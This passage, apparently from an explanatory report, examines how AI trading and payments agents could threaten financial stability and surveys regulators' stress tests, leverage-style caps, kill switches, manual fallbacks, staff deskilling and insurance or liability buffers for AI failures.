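It is also unclear how much speed AI would add. Depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank within a day without AI agents, and American share prices fell and recovered within about half an hour in the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when ordinary trading programs were already faster than today's language models. But further speed could still do harm. When Wang and Saxena had their 400 DeepSeek traders decide every minute instead of every four, the price fell by 35.9% instead of 17.3%.

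Evidence from real markets would be more convincing than these simulations, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to agents trading in a live market. For now, Danielsson and Uthemann's warning about speed has better support than their warning about identical behaviour.

### The Treasury Committee's request

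In January 2026, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee reported that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority did not run stress tests specific to AI, and called on them to start. It concluded that the authorities were not doing enough about the risks of AI. According to the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow, witnesses had warned about cyberattacks, dependence on foreign AI and cloud companies, and trading programs that might amplify herding.

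The authorities replied in April:

- The Bank denied that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that it was already using scenario analysis and simulations. It was also working with foreign authorities to find out when trading agents might herd and make a crisis worse.
- The FCA described its contacts with firms and its "Supercharged Sandbox", in which firms can try out AI with real-world data and extra computing power.
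- The Treasury replied that existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of AI. It expected to make its first decisions in 2026 on which technology companies to designate as critical third parties, which would bring their services to the financial industry under regulators' oversight.

The Bank's herding simulations connect the two questions because they start from how AI agents behave under stress and estimate the effect on the market. The FCA's sandbox is closer to a test of whether a firm's own AI works well. But firms can try an AI system there without testing it in a crisis, and the FCA did not say it would set a crisis scenario for all of them.

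Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that American supervisors have also been asking banks about their AI, including whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank's written answer is much weaker evidence of how its AI performs than a test would be.

### The Bank of England's operational tests

The Bank went further in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include a scenario about frontier AI (the most capable models) in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected these models' hacking and security abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

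An operational test examines whether banks can keep services such as payments running, or restore them quickly, whereas a capital stress test examines whether they can absorb losses. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* explains how it works:

1. The Bank chooses a disruption and invites firms that are important to the financial system. They take part voluntarily and in rotation.
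2. Each firm works out how the disruption would affect its services and sends the Bank data.
3. The firms attend workshops to discuss how they would respond.
4. The Bank considers whether the combined effects could threaten financial stability, through financial losses, interruptions to other services or a loss of confidence.
5. It publishes general findings.

The result is a description of weaknesses rather than a single figure like a capital ratio. The Bank can compare the disruption with its impact tolerance, the longest interruption it considers acceptable for a vital service.

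Firms can learn from such a test even if the exact event never happens. In 2022 the Bank asked them to consider corrupted data in a retail payment system. One finding was that firms should plan to limit harm to customers as well as restore the service. For example, a bank that can't deliver someone's wages on time might lend them money until the payment arrives.

The recent and planned British exercises cover several ways in which AI, or the technology it depends on, could cause trouble:

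| Exercise | Scenario | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operational stress test, 2026 | A cloud computing provider or other outside supplier fails | Findings due in summer 2027 |
| Exercise for financial authorities | Several cyber incidents involving frontier AI happen at once | Scheduled for December 2026 |
| Operational stress test, 2027 | Frontier AI disrupts financial services | Planned |
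| System-wide test of private markets | A deep recession, in which AI companies also lose value | Due to finish in 2027 |
| Next system-wide test | AI is one option | No decision yet |

The last two rows come from Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), which cites people familiar with the Bank's discussions. A system-wide test includes investors and fund managers as well as banks, so it could show whether they would all try to sell the same assets. That would make it a good way to examine herding by AI traders.

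Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system. In August he urged firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once or hits a technology they share (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). US Federal Reserve staff are planning for outcomes that range from an economic boom to attacks on critical infrastructure (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*).

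These exercises mainly test whether the financial system can withstand trouble that AI causes. They can identify a bank that would take three days to restore its payments after an attack, but they are not designed to test whether the bank's own AI would help or hinder the recovery.

The Bank could extend the 2027 test to cover customer chatbots. In the scenario, customers of several banks can't see their balances, and thousands of them ask their bank's chatbot whether their money is safe. Each bank could run its actual chatbot on the same set of questions, and the workshop could compare the answers. The banks would then have some idea whether their chatbots would calm customers, mislead them or start a run.

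## Buffers, fallbacks and simple limits

The Bank of England's 2027 test will show how firms cope with a disruption the Bank chooses, but other protections don't depend on anyone choosing the right one. Banks entered the 2020 pandemic with capital that could absorb losses from a shock no scenario had described. A cap on borrowing limits the damage from any kind of bad loan, and staff who can do a job by hand can keep a service going when software fails for any reason. AI systems can have similar protections, though most can't be financial.

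### The leverage ratio

The leverage ratio caps a bank's borrowing without using any estimate of risk:

leverage ratio = tier 1 capital ÷ total assets

The leverage ratio is a bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mainly the shareholders' stake, divided by its assets. International rules set a minimum of 3%, so a bank can own at most about £33 of assets for each £1 of this capital. The capital ratio in the stress tests gives safer assets a lower weight, whereas the leverage ratio counts £100 of government bonds the same as £100 of loans to a struggling airline.

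Suppose two banks each have £100 of assets and £4 of capital, so both have a leverage ratio of 4%. The first bank's risk-weighted assets are £40, which gives it a capital ratio of 10%. The second bank's are £80, which gives it a capital ratio of 5%. If the first bank's assets turn out to be riskier than their weights imply, its leverage ratio will have been the better warning.

Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, argue that simple rules often work better than complex ones under uncertainty. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006, 37 of which later failed or needed government rescue. Those 37 had started with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors, but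 their risk-weighted capital ratios were not significantly different.

In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) extended this work, which first appeared in full as a Bank of England paper in 2014. Their sample of 116 banks, 42 of which failed, largely overlaps with the earlier one, so the two studies are not independent evidence. For each measure, they found the cutoff that best separated failures from survivors. The table shows the share of failed banks that each cutoff flagged, minus the share of survivors it flagged.

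| Measure at the end of 2006 | Sign of danger | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | Below 4.15% | 40 points |
| Loans ÷ customer deposits | Above 1.42 | 34 points |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | Below 8.72% | 22 points |
| Net stable funding ratio, a complex measure of reliable funding | Below 1.02 | 14 points |
| Cash and government bonds ÷ total assets | Below 4% | 14 points |

The leverage ratio tied with two other measures for the best performance, but simplicity alone wasn't enough. Holdings of cash and government bonds are easy to count, yet they hardly distinguished the banks that failed from those that survived. The study is also weaker evidence against complex models than it looks, because its capital ratios followed the first international rules, which had only a few categories of risk. It can't show how the elaborate models that came later would have performed.

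Aikman and colleagues tested such models by simulation, using corporate default rates from 1920 to 2011. A bank that estimated its capital needs from the last five years of defaults ran out of capital about ten times as often as the rules intended. A bank that used simple fixed weights never ran out with a typical portfolio, but it had to hold about 50% more capital. For the riskiest loans, the model did better than the fixed weights. Adding a floor to the model, which kept the estimated default rate from falling below half its historical average, removed the failures for all but the riskiest loans. This supports adding a simple limit to a model rather than replacing the model with one.

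A standard result in statistics explains why complexity can hurt:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

A simple rule adds bias by leaving things out, while a complex model fitted to little data adds variance by picking up chance patterns. Haldane and Madouros found that with data on only 100 small American banks, a model with five indicators predicted failures worse than any one of the five alone.

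The main objection to the leverage ratio is that it pushes banks towards riskier assets. If every £100 of loans needs the same capital, a bank at its limit earns more by lending to weaker borrowers. Among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, which already faced a leverage limit before the crisis, risk-weighted capital predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that the limit may have encouraged these banks to take more risk, though risk weights may also work better for simpler banks. Regulators now apply both measures, so a bank that games one may still be limited by the other.

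### Simple limits on AI systems

An equivalent for AI would cap what a system can do, however well it performed in tests. For a payments agent:

largest loss = limit per hour × hours until someone stops it

If other software prevents the agent from sending more than £2 million an hour, and staff would stop a faulty agent within three hours, the agent can lose at most £6 million. This maximum holds however likely the fault is and whatever causes it.

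The American trading firm Knight Capital lacked an effective limit of this kind. On 1 August 2012, faulty software sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Engineers trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working.

People can game limits on AI in the same way that banks can game the leverage ratio. An agent with a cap on the size of each payment can still make a thousand small ones, and staff can respond to a cap on the number of payments by giving the agent riskier ones. A tight limit can also block legitimate payments during a surge, so someone needs the authority to raise it. That person should not be the manager whose targets depend on the agent.

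Many financial firms already limit their AI. In the latest survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of firms use AI agents but only 2% grant them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own.

### Planning for a service to fail

Limits reduce the damage from a faulty system, but customers still need the service. British operational resilience rules, which took effect in March 2022, deal with this problem. They require banks and other important financial firms to assume that disruption will happen, and to take these steps:

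1. Name the important services, meaning those whose failure could seriously harm customers or the financial system.
2. Set an impact tolerance for each, including a time limit.
3. List the people, technology, information and suppliers that each service depends on.
4. Test whether the service could stay within its tolerance in severe but plausible disruptions, and fix whatever would prevent it.

Firms had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances. The tests still use scenarios, but a firm can start by assuming that something it relies on is unavailable, without specifying the cause. An AI agent may become unavailable because of a cyberattack, a bankrupt supplier or a government order, and the payments team faces much the same problem each time. A bank can list what its payments depend on far more easily than it can list everything that might go wrong.

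### Two days without the agent

Suppose a bank's AI agent checks 2,000 business payments a day for wrong account details and signs of fraud. About 400 are urgent, such as wages and house purchases. The bank's tolerance is that urgent payments must leave the same day and all others by the end of the next working day. Ten people remain on the team, and each can check a payment by hand in five minutes, or 84 payments in a seven-hour day.

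If the agent is unavailable for two days, staff must check all 2,000 payments from the first day and the 400 urgent ones from the second. The agent can clear the rest when it is running again. Ten people can make only 1,680 of these 2,400 checks, so the bank needs 15 people.

Staff have a harder job if the agent is still running but has started approving bad payments, because they also have to recheck the 2,000 payments it approved the day before. They check these against customers' original instructions, taken from records the agent couldn't alter. The table also shows the case where staff are out of practice and need eight minutes for each check.

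| | Checks due in two days | Staff needed at 5 minutes | Staff needed at 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent unavailable | 2,400 | 15 | 23 |
| Agent can't be trusted | 4,400 | 27 | 42 |

The bank could train people in other departments as a reserve and give them access to the payment system in advance. It also has to decide who can switch the agent off. If managers spend four hours arguing about this on the first day, 15 people will complete 600 fewer checks than needed.

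To test the plan, the bank can turn the agent off for two ordinary days, and later for two days at the end of a month, when many wages are due. It should count late payments and plant some faulty payments to see whether staff catch them. If staff catch all of 50 planted errors, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 6% on their miss rate. The test can also reveal problems that a discussion would miss, such as half the reserve team having forgotten their passwords.

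### Can banks switch their AI off?

Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks, asked 230 American banking professionals in which of four areas of incident response their institution was least prepared. In the resulting *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), about 34% chose procedures for shutting a model off, and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. In June 2026, American Banker covered the survey under the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026). The 72% is the sum of the two figures. The survey does not support the headline, because an institution can be least prepared in an area without lacking procedures for it.

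Every respondent had to choose a weakest area, so the 34% who chose shut-off procedures could include banks with good ones. A Wolters Kluwer press release (2026) nevertheless said these respondents reported that such procedures "aren't in place".

A survey from October 2026 asked a more useful question. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 42% of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries said their banks had no defined way to deactivate models that cross preset boundaries. Only 19% monitored in real time whether their models were getting less accurate. *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) notes that the software companies SAS and Microsoft commissioned the research. Both companies sell AI products, and the banks reported on themselves, so the 42% figure is better than the 72% figure but still rough.

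Supervisors have looked more closely at whether firms could replace their AI. APRA (2026), the Australian financial supervisor, examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025. Some relied heavily on one provider for many uses of AI, and few had tested plans to leave or replace a critical provider, though APRA gives no percentages. It now expects firms to have a credible fallback wherever AI supports critical operations.

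British financial firms also depend heavily on outside AI suppliers. The headline figure in Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, comes from a Bank of England and FCA survey completed by about 100 firms. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety.

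A second supplier's model can serve as a fallback, but it may run on the same cloud computers as the first. In the survey, three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. If two models are each unavailable 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, both are down about 0.11% of the time.

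Corporate Compliance Insights also argues that a bank must decide before an incident who has the authority to shut a model off, because a model can repeat one fault across thousands of decisions. But if nobody can take over the agent's work, the bank will have no service after the shutdown, even if it can stop the agent within a minute.

### Staff who have lost practice

A manual fallback depends on people still being able to do the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled, even though they must still take over when something unusual happens.

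A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues provides some evidence from medicine. It covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

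A 2014 study by Casner and colleagues suggests that some skills last longer than others. They tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they often had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failures. Payments staff might similarly remember how to enter a payment but be much worse at noticing a suspicious one.

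People who review an AI system's work every day may still get out of practice, because they may simply agree with it. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 34% of respondents chose this tendency, called automation bias, as the greatest human risk to AI safety at their institutions. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board think it matters more that firms retain overall accountability than that people review the AI's work. Managers who are accountable have a reason to prepare, but the firm still needs a way to check payments.

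A better arrangement is for staff to do some cases from the beginning, without seeing the AI's answer. In the payments example, 40 randomly chosen checks a day would take one person less than three and a half hours. If the agent began approving 5% of payments wrongly, the chance of the sample including at least one wrong approval on the first day would be 87%. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would be only 4%. The checks are useful for keeping staff in practice and spotting widespread faults, but not for finding rare errors.

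### Insurance, liability funds and capital

Governments could also create a financial buffer by requiring AI developers to buy insurance, pay into a common fund or hold capital as banks do.

Compulsory insurance would help ensure that victims get paid, and an insurer that charges careless developers more gives them a reason to improve. But insurers need data on past losses to set a price, and they need losses to be largely unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a £1 million claim. It expects to pay £10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will almost never exceed £25 million. If all the companies use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the other.

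Insurers could exclude AI from their policies or cap what they pay. A cap makes the risk insurable but leaves the largest losses with the victims or the government.

The American nuclear industry has a common fund for losses too large for one insurer. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the country's reactor operators contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. This gives each company an interest in the safety of the others. A fund for AI could do the same, but only a few leading developers would share the cost, and one failure could harm people in many countries.

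The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed combining compulsory insurance with punitive damages. He argues that a developer can't pay for a large enough catastrophe after it happens, so courts should charge more for smaller accidents caused by the same kind of risk-taking. Developers would then pay for some dangers before the worst occurs. The proposal depends on smaller accidents happening first, and on courts being able to judge how much worse they might have been.

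Regulators could base an AI developer's capital requirement on its own estimates of risk, but the German banks that used their own models to set capital underestimated defaults. A fixed share of revenue would be harder to manipulate, but it would require little capital from a company that gives away a dangerous model for free. Banks must hold capital even against risk factors they can't model, so a lack of data need not rule out a capital requirement for AI.

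Capital also protects people only if the developer has to bear the loss. A bank automatically loses money when a borrower defaults, but when a chatbot gives harmful advice, the loss falls on the user unless a contract or a court shifts it to the developer. Liability law therefore has to be in place before capital can protect people. New EU rules on defective products, due to apply from 9 December 2026, cover software and allow people to claim for injury or damaged property without proving that the producer was careless, though they still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

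### Harm that money can't repair

Capital works well for a bank because the bank owes its depositors money, and shareholders' money can fully cover a loss on bad loans. If an AI system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, paying the patient's family doesn't reverse the overdose. Similarly, compensation after a blackout doesn't supply the power people needed during it.

In these cases the buffer must be whatever the service would run short of. For a hospital this may be pharmacists who can check doses, paper copies of patients' records and time before a drug is given. For electricity grids it is spare generating capacity. Grid operators in continental Europe together hold 3,000 megawatts of fast reserve, enough to replace two of the largest generating units if they suddenly fail for any reason.

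Even a buffer of this kind covers only one type of shortage. The reserve replaces missing power, but it was not designed to control the rising voltage that led to the Spanish and Portuguese blackout of 2025. Dexia had enough capital to pass its stress test but still could not find enough lenders. An organisation that relies on AI therefore needs to ask what it would lack if the system stopped or gave wrong answers. One department might lack trained people, and another might lack accurate records.

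Delaying an action can help where neither money nor spare staff would be enough. If a bank holds a payments agent's transfers for an hour, staff can cancel them in that time at no cost. A hospital can have a pharmacist approve an unusual dose before a nurse gives it. Article 15 of the AI Act allows for backups and fail-safe plans, but the provider still has to work out which actions can safely wait. Grid software that must respond within seconds leaves no time for a person to approve each action, so its limits have to be in place before an emergency starts.
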